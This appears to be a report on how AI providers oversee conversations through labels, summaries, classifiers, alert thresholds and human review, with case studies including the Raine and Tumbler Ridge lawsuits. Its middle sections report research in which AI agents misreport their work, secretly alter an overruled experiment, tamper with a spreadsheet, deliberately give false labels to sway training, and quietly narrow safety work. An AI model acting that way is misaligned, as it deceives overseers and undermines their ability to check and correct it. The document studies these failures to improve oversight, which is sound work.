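The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. A human labeller rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is good evidence that the model applied the scales as intended, but 50 conversations are too few to establish the rate of something so rare. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for reality distortion. If the model had wrongly given that rating to 0.5% of the 110,233 conversations it analyzed, nearly half of the 1,140 would be mistakes,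 and a test on 50 conversations could easily miss an error rate that low.

In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the small model also wrongly discarded about 12% of those that the larger one would have called moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues caution against reading their figures as precise estimates. Claude was also judging Claude's conversations, so a blind spot that the models share could have lowered the rates further.

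In one case, the clusters revealed a mistake in the labels. Opus 4.5 was supposed to find users who treated the AI as an authority over them, and some of the users it labeled did call the AI "Master". But in one of the larger clusters, users made the AI call *them* "Master". A table of rates would have counted both as the same problem. Clustering the conversations that share a label is an easy way for an overseer to check which behaviors the label actually covers.

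Potential for harm also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study looked at conversations one at a time. If a chatbot turned a man against his family over months, with one mild remark a night, each conversation might get a rating of "mild" or "none". Anthropic acknowledges that its current safeguards also work mostly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. The account summaries that Sumers and colleagues designed could in principle help detect such patterns, but they would greatly reduce users' privacy.

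### Outside researchers in 2026

An Anthropic researcher led the disempowerment study, and two researchers from outside the company supervised it. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May without seeing any of them.

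Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the procedure. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and tested them on a public set of chats. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff approved the final versions, and Anthropic ran the studies on its own servers. The researchers received only the titles, descriptions and sizes of clusters, and tallies for the multiple-choice questions. All the conversations came from consumer accounts, so the studies did not cover business customers.

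Before handing anything over, Anthropic's staff read every cluster and withheld or edited some of them.

| Group | Conversations | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse. The ones it withheld described how users had got around its safeguards rather than what they were trying to do. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions. It strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading clusters, an error that is hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

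The redactions are small and sensible, because publishing a description of a working trick would help other people use it. Although they matter little to a study of how people work with AI, the missing few per cent would be the most useful part of the data for a researcher who wants to judge Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic told the groups why it had changed or removed each cluster, but they could not check its reasons against the conversations.

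The groups had considerable freedom in other respects. Under their agreements, Anthropic could review their work only for users' privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and material that might help people break its rules. They could publish findings that embarrassed the company, and Anthropic released the same data to the public. But Anthropic picked groups it already knew, paid for the runs, and had the final say over which data to share.

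Stanford found that more than half of conversations involved work with serious consequences, such as legal or financial questions. Oxford's early results link Claude's warmth to more positive users, and its refusals and disagreements to users who push back. METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. The pilot shows that outsiders can use a provider's data to study their own questions, including questions about how the AI behaves. None of the three set out to look for abuse, so the pilot did not test whether outsiders could find a harm that the provider had missed or preferred not to look for.

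Anthropic found the process slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to expand it. When a study turns up a category of misuse, the company passes the grouped data to its Safeguards team. Unlike the researchers, authorised members of that team can trace a pattern back to specific accounts.

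## How labels and summaries hide failures

Most overseers cannot trace a cluster back to its conversations, so they never recover what the labels and summaries left out. Some loss is unavoidable, and a result from information theory shows there is a limit to how good any reduced record can be.

### The best a summary can do

The result is the *data-processing inequality*. If software makes a summary from a conversation's text and nothing else, then

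I(harm; summary) ≤ I(harm; text)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, no summary can separate harmful conversations from harmless ones better than the full text can for an ideal reader, someone with unlimited time and skill. An ideal reader with the text could write the same summary and apply the same rule to it as the overseer does. She can therefore always match the overseer's results, and she may be able to beat them.

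Suppose a model puts the label "asks for money" on 30% of harmful conversations and 10% of ordinary ones. An overseer who sees only the label can flag some share p of the labelled conversations and some share q of the unlabelled ones:

detection rate = 0.3p + 0.7q

false positive rate = 0.1p + 0.9q

gap between them = 0.2 × (p − q)

The gap between the true and false positive rates is widest, at 20 percentage points, when the overseer flags every labelled conversation and no others. In the hypothetical service, that rule would flag 30 of the day's 100 harmful conversations along with 99,990 harmless ones. Flagging everything would catch all 100, but it would also flag every harmless conversation, so the gap would be zero. A better model can't widen the gap beyond 20 points if it sees only the label.

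The inequality allows a summary to be as good as the text. For example, a one-word label that was always right about harm would keep everything an overseer needs for flagging. The inequality also applies only to records made from the same text. A summary of a whole account draws on more conversations, so it can reveal a click farm that no single conversation would.

The best argument for summaries is that reviewers don't have time to read every conversation in full. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each conversation can read 240 in an eight-hour day. If she picks them at random from the hypothetical service, she will find a harmful one about every 42 days. At ten seconds each, she can read 2,880 summaries a day. Even if a fifth of the summaries of harmful conversations fail to show the harm, she will find one that does about every four days, not counting the time she spends checking it.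 Reviewers' time is scarce in practice too. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), only about 50 records of agents' work a week reach manual review at Anthropic.

Summaries that lose a little information from every conversation can still be worth using, but not when the losses fall mainly on the harmful conversations.

### Omissions

For the woman who asked about painkillers, the summary might be "User asks how much of a painkiller is safe with another medicine; assistant gives a dose and suggests asking a pharmacist." This is accurate, but it leaves out the size of the dose, so a reader can't tell that the advice was dangerous.

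In Sumers and colleagues' study, reviewers judged 98% of interaction summaries complete enough for someone to decide whether there was harm. If the same rate held in the hypothetical service, 20,000 summaries a day would be incomplete, and all 100 harmful conversations could be among them.

| Incomplete summaries of the 999,900 harmless conversations | Incomplete summaries of the 100 harmful conversations | Overall completeness |
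|---|---|---|
| 19,998 | 2 | 98% |
| 19,950 | 50 | 98% |
| 19,900 | 100 | 98% |

Harmful conversations are too rare to affect average completeness much. If a summariser went from reporting every harm to omitting every harm, it would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

The last row is an extreme case, and Tamkin and colleagues found that incomplete summaries tended to keep the more harmful requests, which is some evidence against it. But a dangerous request can be one line in a session of several hundred thousand tokens, where a summariser can more easily miss it than in a short chat. An overseer can't tell from the 98% which row is closest to the truth, and needs a separate test on conversations already known to be harmful to find out.

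### Conversations that no model read

Summaries and labels can also be missing because the conversation never reached the model meant to read it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts had missed some. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and identified a fourth incident in them, from January 2026.

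Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that had them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search whose first pass excluded 98% of the transcripts.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a longer gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier for biological risks did not run on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on the company's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers the same gap, which involved about 50,000 people. A commentary titled *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* traces the problem to a setting meant for internal tests, which turned off both the classifier's ability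 to block conversations and its labels. An overseer checking the labels on these conversations would have found no warnings, whether or not anyone had asked anything dangerous.

Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could later have Claude Sonnet 5 scan them, which would have been impossible under zero data retention. Staff read 62 conversations that the scan had marked as high risk, excluding those from deliberate testing, and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

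### Lost order, hidden topics and averages

A summary can include every important event but lose the order in which they happened. For example, "The agent removed duplicate files from a shared drive, and an employee asked it to stop" accurately describes the agent that kept deleting files after an employee told it to stop, but it would also describe an agent that stopped immediately. The overseer therefore has to ask what the agent did after each instruction.

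Order also matters for detecting misuse. The man defrauding the widow asks the AI first for love letters, then for a message asking her to pay a hospital bill, and then for wording to get past her bank. A list of topics would show only love letters, a hospital bill and a bank. The list would be the same for a woman who asks for help because her bank has blocked a payment to a hospital, and then for help writing a love letter to her husband from the ward.

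Clustering loses more, because each conversation goes into only one cluster. Anthropic estimated in August 2026, in guidance for outside researchers who work with its clusters, that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. In the hypothetical service, that would be 100,000 conversations a day. If someone spends 20 messages improving a résumé and two on forging a payslip, the conversation will probably go into the résumé cluster, and nobody looking at the map will see the forgery.

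A cluster's average concern score can hide a few romance frauds among thousands of love letters. It can also make a serious problem look minor. Suppose two clusters each hold 1,000 conversations, scored from 1 to 5.

| Cluster | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicines | 950 conversations at 1, and 50 at 5 | 1.2 |
| Complaints about landlords | 800 conversations at 1, and 200 at 2 | 1.2 |

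An overseer who sorts clusters by average concern will rank these two together, although only the first contains anything serious.

Changes in a cluster's size are also unreliable evidence that conversations have changed. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, partly because the model words its summaries differently each time. If a cluster about romantic letters grows from 3,140 conversations to 3,600, the cause may be a new scam, or the software may have grouped similar conversations differently. For counting, Anthropic recommends having a model sort conversations into fixed categories, and using clusters to learn what each category contains.

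### Wording that is too mild or too strong

A summarizer could describe the romance fraudster's last request as "User asks for help explaining a transfer to a bank." A reviewer with 2,000 summaries to read would pass over that line, but would probably stop at "User asks for wording that will keep a bank from questioning an older person's transfer."

Anthropic's guidance mainly addresses the opposite error. Anthropic instructs Claude to describe harmful topics specifically when naming clusters and to slightly prefer names that make harmful behaviour clear. Claude also tends to name a problem, even a small one, when someone asks it to look for one. As a result, it may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A cluster's name also tends to reflect its most worrying members, so it can sound worse than the typical conversation inside.

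This bias makes sense for a safety team, which would rather check a harmless cluster than overlook a bad one, but it is a problem for anyone who treats the cluster names as findings. A regulator who reads that a cluster of 4,000 conversations shows "uncritical sycophancy" may be looking at conversations in which the assistant agreed with users, many of whom were right.

Exaggeration is worst when a question has no "nothing notable" option. In an invented example from Anthropic, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running. Claude will find an attitude every time, and might conclude that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing any conclusions about harm from such questions, and advises clustering only the conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged.

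### Accuracy figures that do not carry over

About 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their clusters, but this figure has the same weakness as the 98%, since any number of the harmful conversations could be among them. It also covers only questions about a conversation's topic. The 2024 tests did not check how well Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and Anthropic says that nobody should cite the published accuracy figures to support clusters of that kind. Topic is easier to judge, because two people who read the same chat will usually agree that it is about a divorce but may well disagree about whether the assistant was too quick to take one side.

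This affects some of the tool's most interesting results. Oxford's questions about Claude's warmth and the clusters in which Sharma and colleagues found Claude confirming users' delusions both require judgments about behaviour. Those clusters are still good evidence that such conversations occur, since a model is unlikely to invent thousands of similar ones, but they are weaker evidence of how common the conversations are.

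### Agents that report on their own work

The distortions described so far are accidental. The risk of distortion is greater when whoever writes the summary has something to hide or protect, and AI agents routinely write the only account of their work that anyone reads.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used models to check about 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions for "overselling", such as declaring an unfinished task done or concealing an error. It found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from the research group Transluce's own traffic. The two groups differ in their users, models and tasks, so an overseer can't assume that either rate applies to another company. At the higher rate, a firm whose agents complete 1,000 sessions a day would receive about 18 seriously misleading reports daily.

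Many of these cases may be honest mistakes, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate case in a simulation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent on a fictional AI project. After the project lead overruled its objection to an experiment, the model secretly altered the run so that the experiment had no effect. It then posted a status summary reporting that the run had completed successfully with no operational errors. The run had completed, but the summary left out the alteration.

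The project lead then asked whether the run had used the approved inputs and whether the summary had left out any changes. Gemini admitted what it had done. It might have lied, but a direct question is a harder test than a request for a summary because the agent can't deceive just by leaving something out.

Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed an intervention in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20, and ten other models never did in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. The researchers had searched for situations that would produce such failures, and Gemini's output mentioned in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often models conceal interventions in real work.

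An agent can also change the records that other people rely on. In another simulation, the founder of a failing company had paid himself $35,000 and asked an agent to tidy the spreadsheet that listed the payment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced the entry with a general reserve for closing costs. Anyone who later opened the file would have found an ordinary expense and a total that matched what the founder had told his investors. GPT-5.5 tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs, and the other models did so in anywhere from none to all 20. The transcript showed the change each time, so a separate model summarising the agent's actions would have had the evidence that was missing from the spreadsheet.

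Companies also have an interest in how they describe themselves, which matters because regulators mostly work from companies' own documents. Anthropic gave Claude internal records and had it review part of the August Risk Report. According to The Next Web, Claude judged one section "more reassuring than the full record" and objected that Anthropic had removed one especially informative incident entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that some would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. Claude is not a neutral reviewer of a report about Claude, but unlike outside readers, it could compare the report with the records.

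### Labels that models falsified

Lynch and colleagues also found that a labelling model may give the wrong label, even when it can identify the right one, to avoid the consequences of the right label. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. They then asked other models to label whether it had followed the instruction. The right label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, the researchers said that developers would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

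Claude Mythos Preview then chose the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts, and four other Claude models did so in 62% to 83%. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning that the transcript showed a refusal, and that an honest label would train future models to obey harmful orders. The researchers then varied the prompt to see what changed the answers.

| Prompt | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
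|---|---|---|
| Developers will discourage behaviour labelled "non-compliant" | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Developers will discourage behaviour labelled "compliant" | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The first two rows used identical transcripts, so the stated use of the labels must explain the difference. Ambiguity in the question also contributed. Some models argued that refusing a harmful order counts as complying with a higher rule, and the stricter definition ruled out that argument. As a side effect, Mythos Preview gave no usable label in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it refused to choose. When given the option to decline, the Claude models mostly declined, and none gave the correct label.

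Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels under the first prompt, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are safer labellers in general, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as right and did not look as hard for subjects that might lead the other models to mislabel.

The danger lies in labels about AI behaviour, particularly when the labelling model shares the values of the model it is judging. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a model would protect a romance fraudster. An overseer can reduce this danger by defining each label strictly and not telling the model what the labels are for, although it may guess. Letting the model decline also helps, if someone counts the refusals and reads those cases. Having a second company's model label a sample would reveal some of the disagreements.

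### A written concern that went unread

In Anthropic's own research, a problem went unnoticed for three days even though an agent had written it down. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* gives the fullest account. Several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety experiment to find training data that looks harmless to monitoring software but makes a model misbehave, so that Anthropic could learn about the danger. The researchers seldom dealt with the agents directly and followed the work through automatic scores, summaries, and the datasets the agents produced.

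One agent became uneasy. It accepted that the research was legitimate but decided to stop looking for new methods and only improve existing ones, and it recorded that decision in the notebook. Other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores kept developing normally because they measured the datasets the agents handed in, and the agents were still handing them in. After three days, someone thought progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the explanation.

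Anthropic was troubled that the agents had held back effort on safety work without anyone noticing, and that the behaviour had spread from one agent to the others. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi is less worried about the agents' motives, since their task was to invent ways to make models misbehave and some reluctance seems reasonable. thezvi suspects a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, and argues that Claude needs to be free to refuse openly if Anthropic wants to hear about refusals. The two views are compatible. A clear way to decline would have helped the agent that objected, but someone would still have needed to look at the refusals.

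Unlike most overseers, the researchers had access to everything they needed, but none of the measures they watched covered whether the agents were still doing their assigned task. A model reading the notebook each day and answering "Has any agent declined or narrowed its task?" would probably have caught the change on the first day.

That check works only while agents write down their real reasons. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that models do not always state their reasoning accurately, and its training may since have made the problem worse. thezvi quotes the company admitting that its scoring software accidentally had access to models' private reasoning during training, which can reward models for writing reasoning that scores well. The error affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.2% to 2.7% for several other models. Anthropic believes the error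 made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

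## Setting alarms and deciding when to read a conversation

When a harm is rare, even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms. Whoever sets up the oversight has to decide how many false alarms reviewers can handle, and how much of a conversation a reviewer may read after each alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the hypothetical service, with 100 harmful conversations among its 1,000,000 a day, uses a classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Precision is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. The general formula is

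precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

A higher detection rate would barely improve precision, which would rise only to 1.0% even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful conversations. To reach 50% precision with detection still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one mistake in 11,000 harmless conversations.

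The argument comes from intrusion detection, the use of software to spot break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how well such a system works, and that the rate it needs may be too low to achieve. The fallacy is to conclude from "90% detection, 1% false positives" that a flagged conversation is probably harmful, without considering how common harmful conversations are.

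The usual remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check has the same error rates, it leaves 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones. Precision rises to 45%, but nine more harmful conversations are missed. The second check can also use a slower and more expensive model, since it reads only about 1% of the traffic.

This works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently, and they often won't. Both may wrongly flag a novelist's scene about a poisoning, for example. If the second check repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 3,000 would remain and precision would be 2.6%. Two models that read the same summary are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Giving them different evidence helps, such as the text to one and the account's history to the other.

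### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers give a score, and the overseer chooses the threshold above which a score triggers a flag. The table shows invented results for one day, assuming two minutes of reading per flag.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 15 | 15 | 1 hour |
| 0.95 | 40 | 200 | 8 hours |
| 0.80 | 70 | 2,000 | 69 hours |
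| 0.50 | 90 | 9,999 | 336 hours |

Nine reviewers working eight-hour days have 72 hours of reading time a day, which suggests a threshold of 0.80. Setting it at 0.50 would not help, because most of the queue would go unread, and a flag that nobody reads in time is a miss, whatever the classifier's detection rate.

Whether to hire more reviewers depends on what they would find. Moving from 0.80 to 0.50 adds 8,019 flags, of which 20 are right. That is 267 hours of reading, or about $535 per extra case if an hour costs $40. For a fraud that would cost its victim $10,000, this is a bargain even if a review prevents only one such fraud in ten. For a burst of advertising spam that does $50 of damage, it is a waste, and so is the step from 0.95 to 0.80, at about $81 per case. The rule is to read a conversation when

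chance of harm × cost of a miss > cost of a review

The chance of harm here refers to conversations near the threshold. At 0.50, precision is 0.9% across all flags but only 0.25% among those the last step added. The loss from a miss should include only harm that a review could still prevent.

Besides costing wages, reviews intrude on users' privacy. In the last step, a stranger reads 400 harmless conversations for each extra harmful one found. That intrusion is hard to price, so a provider may prefer to limit how many harmless conversations its staff may read for each harmful one they find.

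The rule also implies that each harm needs its own threshold, and that the queue should be sorted by expected damage instead of by score. A conversation with a 2% chance that someone is planning an attack should come before one with a 60% chance of spam.

### Counting flags per account

Flags become more informative when software adds them up for each account. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to fraudsters, and every account has 30 conversations a month. Ten of each fraudster's conversations are harmful. The classifier flags half of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones.

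| Rule for reviewing an account | Fraudsters flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag in the month | 100 | About 26,000 | 0.4% |
| At least three flags in the month | 95 | About 330 | 22% |

Both rows use the same classifier. Waiting for a third flag misses five more fraudsters but spares more than 25,000 honest users a review.

In real accounts, false flags tend to fall on the same people, so the novelist will pass three in a week. Heavy users also collect more false flags, which is a reason to compare accounts of similar volume, as with the anomaly scores described earlier. Waiting for more flags also delays the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. A provider can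 wait for a third sign of spam, but not when the signs suggest that someone is about to die.

### The flags alleged in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and it also gives the scores. Fortune (2025) reported the same total.

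| Score | Messages, as alleged |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | 23 |
| Over 50% | 181 |
| All flagged messages | 377 |

An overseer who looked only at scores over 90% would have seen 6% of these flags. The weekly count, which allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 in April 2025, would have been harder to overlook.

Measuring flagged messages as a share of the total would have hidden their increase. The complaint alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. If "a few dozen" means about 40, roughly 1% of messages were flagged at both ends of the period. Dividing by volume makes sense for spam, but here the growing volume was itself a warning.

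Single scores could also fail when the danger was greatest. According to the complaint, the last image Adam uploaded, which showed preparations for his suicide, scored 0% for self-harm risk. A person who saw the image alongside the previous month's flags would have recognized the risk without a score.

The family alleges that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them for human review, and chose not to. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied in court that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it.

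That reply is about what caused the death. It and the alleged flags could both be true, since a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times while nobody looks at the account. To judge whether an alarm on this pattern would have been practical, an overseer would need to know, besides these counts, how many other accounts had a similar rise and how many of those users were in danger.

### Who may open a conversation

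When an alarm goes off, someone has to decide how much to read. A sound procedure is to read little at first and to require better evidence before each further step. The table sets out one version that an overseer could adopt.

| Step | Evidence required | What the reviewer may open | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | A flag above the threshold | The summary and the messages it cites | No one; any trained reviewer may do it |
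| Whole conversation | Cited messages that support the flag or remain unclear | That conversation | The reviewer, who writes down a reason |
| Account history | A confirmed serious violation, or signs of a pattern | Summaries of other conversations, then the relevant ones | A second, senior reviewer |
| Report to police or family | Credible danger to a person, or a legal duty | Only what the recipient needs | Specialists in law and threat assessment |

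In the romance fraud, the first reviewer would read messages 9, 17 and 23. The last of these asks for wording to get past the widow's bank, which justifies opening the other 23 messages. A senior reviewer could then approve a search of the account for other victims, without anyone needing to read the man's questions about his back pain. If a life may be at risk, a reviewer should be able to skip the approvals and justify that decision the same day.

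A log should record each step: the flag, who read the conversation and when, which messages they opened, why, and what they decided. Someone outside the review team should check the log. Conversations opened without a flag may mean that an employee is snooping. If reviewers keep opening whole conversations and finding nothing, the summaries or the threshold need to be improved.

OpenAI's procedure has a similar outline. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation, including the surrounding messages and patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on for closer review. A limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Reviewers have "limited" access through secure systems, but OpenAI doesn't say in this document how many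 messages a reviewer may open or how often staff read conversations that turn out to be harmless.

With Anthropic's hierarchical summaries, reviewers start from the whole account instead, so they see more of a person's activity at the first step.

Users can appeal OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, last updated in July 2026, says that the company may notify users of an action and the reasons for it, and that it reverses the action if an appeal succeeds. OpenAI also takes reports from users, which matter more on services whose operators cannot read messages. But users can appeal only when there has been an action. The log is the only protection for someone whose conversation a reviewer read and cleared, because that person may never learn of the review.

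### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

According to Canadian authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people at her home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI explained what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, from its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). An automated system detected her account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered a ban and a referral to police. They banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the company's standard for a referral. She later used a second account, which OpenAI found only after police had released her name, even though it had a system for spotting banned users who return.

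Victims' families and survivors have sued. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers the 30 complaints filed in September 2026, and *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers an amended complaint and a motion by OpenAI from December.

| Question | What plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's reply |
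|---|---|---|
| Did the account meet the standard for telling police? | Investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral, which the company rejected twice | Reviewers found no credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided? | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane, with approval from Sam Altman | Neither man was involved |
| Why? | To protect the company's reputation and valuation | Public relations and valuation played no part |
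| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | It discussed mass-casualty planning and suggested presenting violent prompts as fiction | It declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged professional help in over 500 messages |

The court has not ruled on whether OpenAI is liable, and a hearing on the company's motion to dismiss is due in February 2027. Altman has apologised for the failure to report the account (Claims Journal, 2026).

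In either version of events, the first alarm worked. Software found the account among hundreds of millions of users, and people read what it flagged. Since they had the content itself, a better summary would not have settled the matter. The dispute is about the last step, deciding whether to tell someone outside the company.

The failure on the second account was different. The December complaint alleges that ChatGPT's final message came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". A title is a very short summary, and if the allegation is true, this one was alarming enough to justify reading the conversation. OpenAI cites the 1,800 refusals as evidence that its model behaved well, but if many of them happened on the second account, their accumulation should also have led a reviewer to examine it.

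OpenAI adds in its motion that more than 10,000 messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff. That is weak evidence that there was nothing to report, because the company has since accepted that a dangerous user might not discuss the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible several months before the letter, and that it would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today. The company also promised to reassess its detection thresholds periodically.

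Looser criteria would mostly refer people who won't attack anyone, again because the base rate is so low. Suppose reviewers ban 1,000 accounts a year for violent content and two of the users will attack someone. Referring all 1,000 would send police after 998 people who won't, including some who are ill and some who are writing fiction. A stricter rule that referred 50 accounts, including one attacker's, would have a precision of 2% and miss the other attacker. Reviewers can see threats in a conversation, but the text may not reveal whether its author owns a gun.

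Canadians disagree about the remedy. Osman (2026) reported that Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) would rather have companies disclose more about how they handle such cases. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, objects that limiting who can use chatbots does not settle what a company must do once its systems detect alarming behaviour. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who profit from them.

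Outsiders have gained some access since. By April, Canada's AI safety institute could see all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The protocols contain the rules but don't show how reviewers applied them. British Columbia wanted the conversations, and Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI refused to share them. In December a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to release most of the exchanges. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that federal communications privacy law covered the accounts.

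### What is left to read

Reviewers can read only the text the provider has kept. A provider that deleted all text after 30 days could not have carried out Solomon's request to re-examine a year of flagged messages. If it had kept the scores after deleting the text, it could still have seen the weekly count of flagged messages rise from December to April, as in the Raine complaint, but it could not have checked whether the flags were right. Keeping text longer helps investigators but leaves more for a thief to steal or a court to release.

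Retention terms are therefore part of an alarm's design. An overseer comparing contracts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft should look for separate retention periods for ordinary text, flagged text and labels, because a short period for ordinary text may not apply to flagged text or labels. The contract should also state whether a customer can switch off human review, and which exceptions still apply if it does.

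Under zero data retention, a flag may arrive after the text has gone. Some evidence remains.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Category and severity of the alert | Provider | What the classifier concluded |
| Metadata | Provider | Volume, timing and names of tools |
| The customer's own logs | Customer | The conversation, if the customer kept it and will share it |
| New requests | Provider's automated checks | Whether the activity continues |

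OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both rely on the customer's own logs.

A provider in this position cannot check an alert by reading the conversation, so it should decide beforehand how many alerts justify which action. Even with two independent checks, 55% of the alerts in the example above were wrong, which is too many to justify closing a hospital's account over a single alert. After high-severity alerts on three separate days, the provider could require the customer to investigate and report back, and suspend the account if the customer refused. A customer that appealed would have to produce the text to clear itself.

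### Alerts and reports for parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in autumn 2025, some months after Adam Raine's death. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can change the teenager's settings but cannot read the conversations. In rare cases, when software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. It shares only the information needed to keep the teenager safe.

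The human review should remove many false alarms, though it adds some delay. This review matters because a family can't average out mistakes over many alerts, as a safety team can. A parent may get one alert in several years, with no way to tell whether such alerts are usually right, and a false one could damage a teenager's trust. It is therefore better for a parent to respond to an alert by starting a conversation than by making an accusation.

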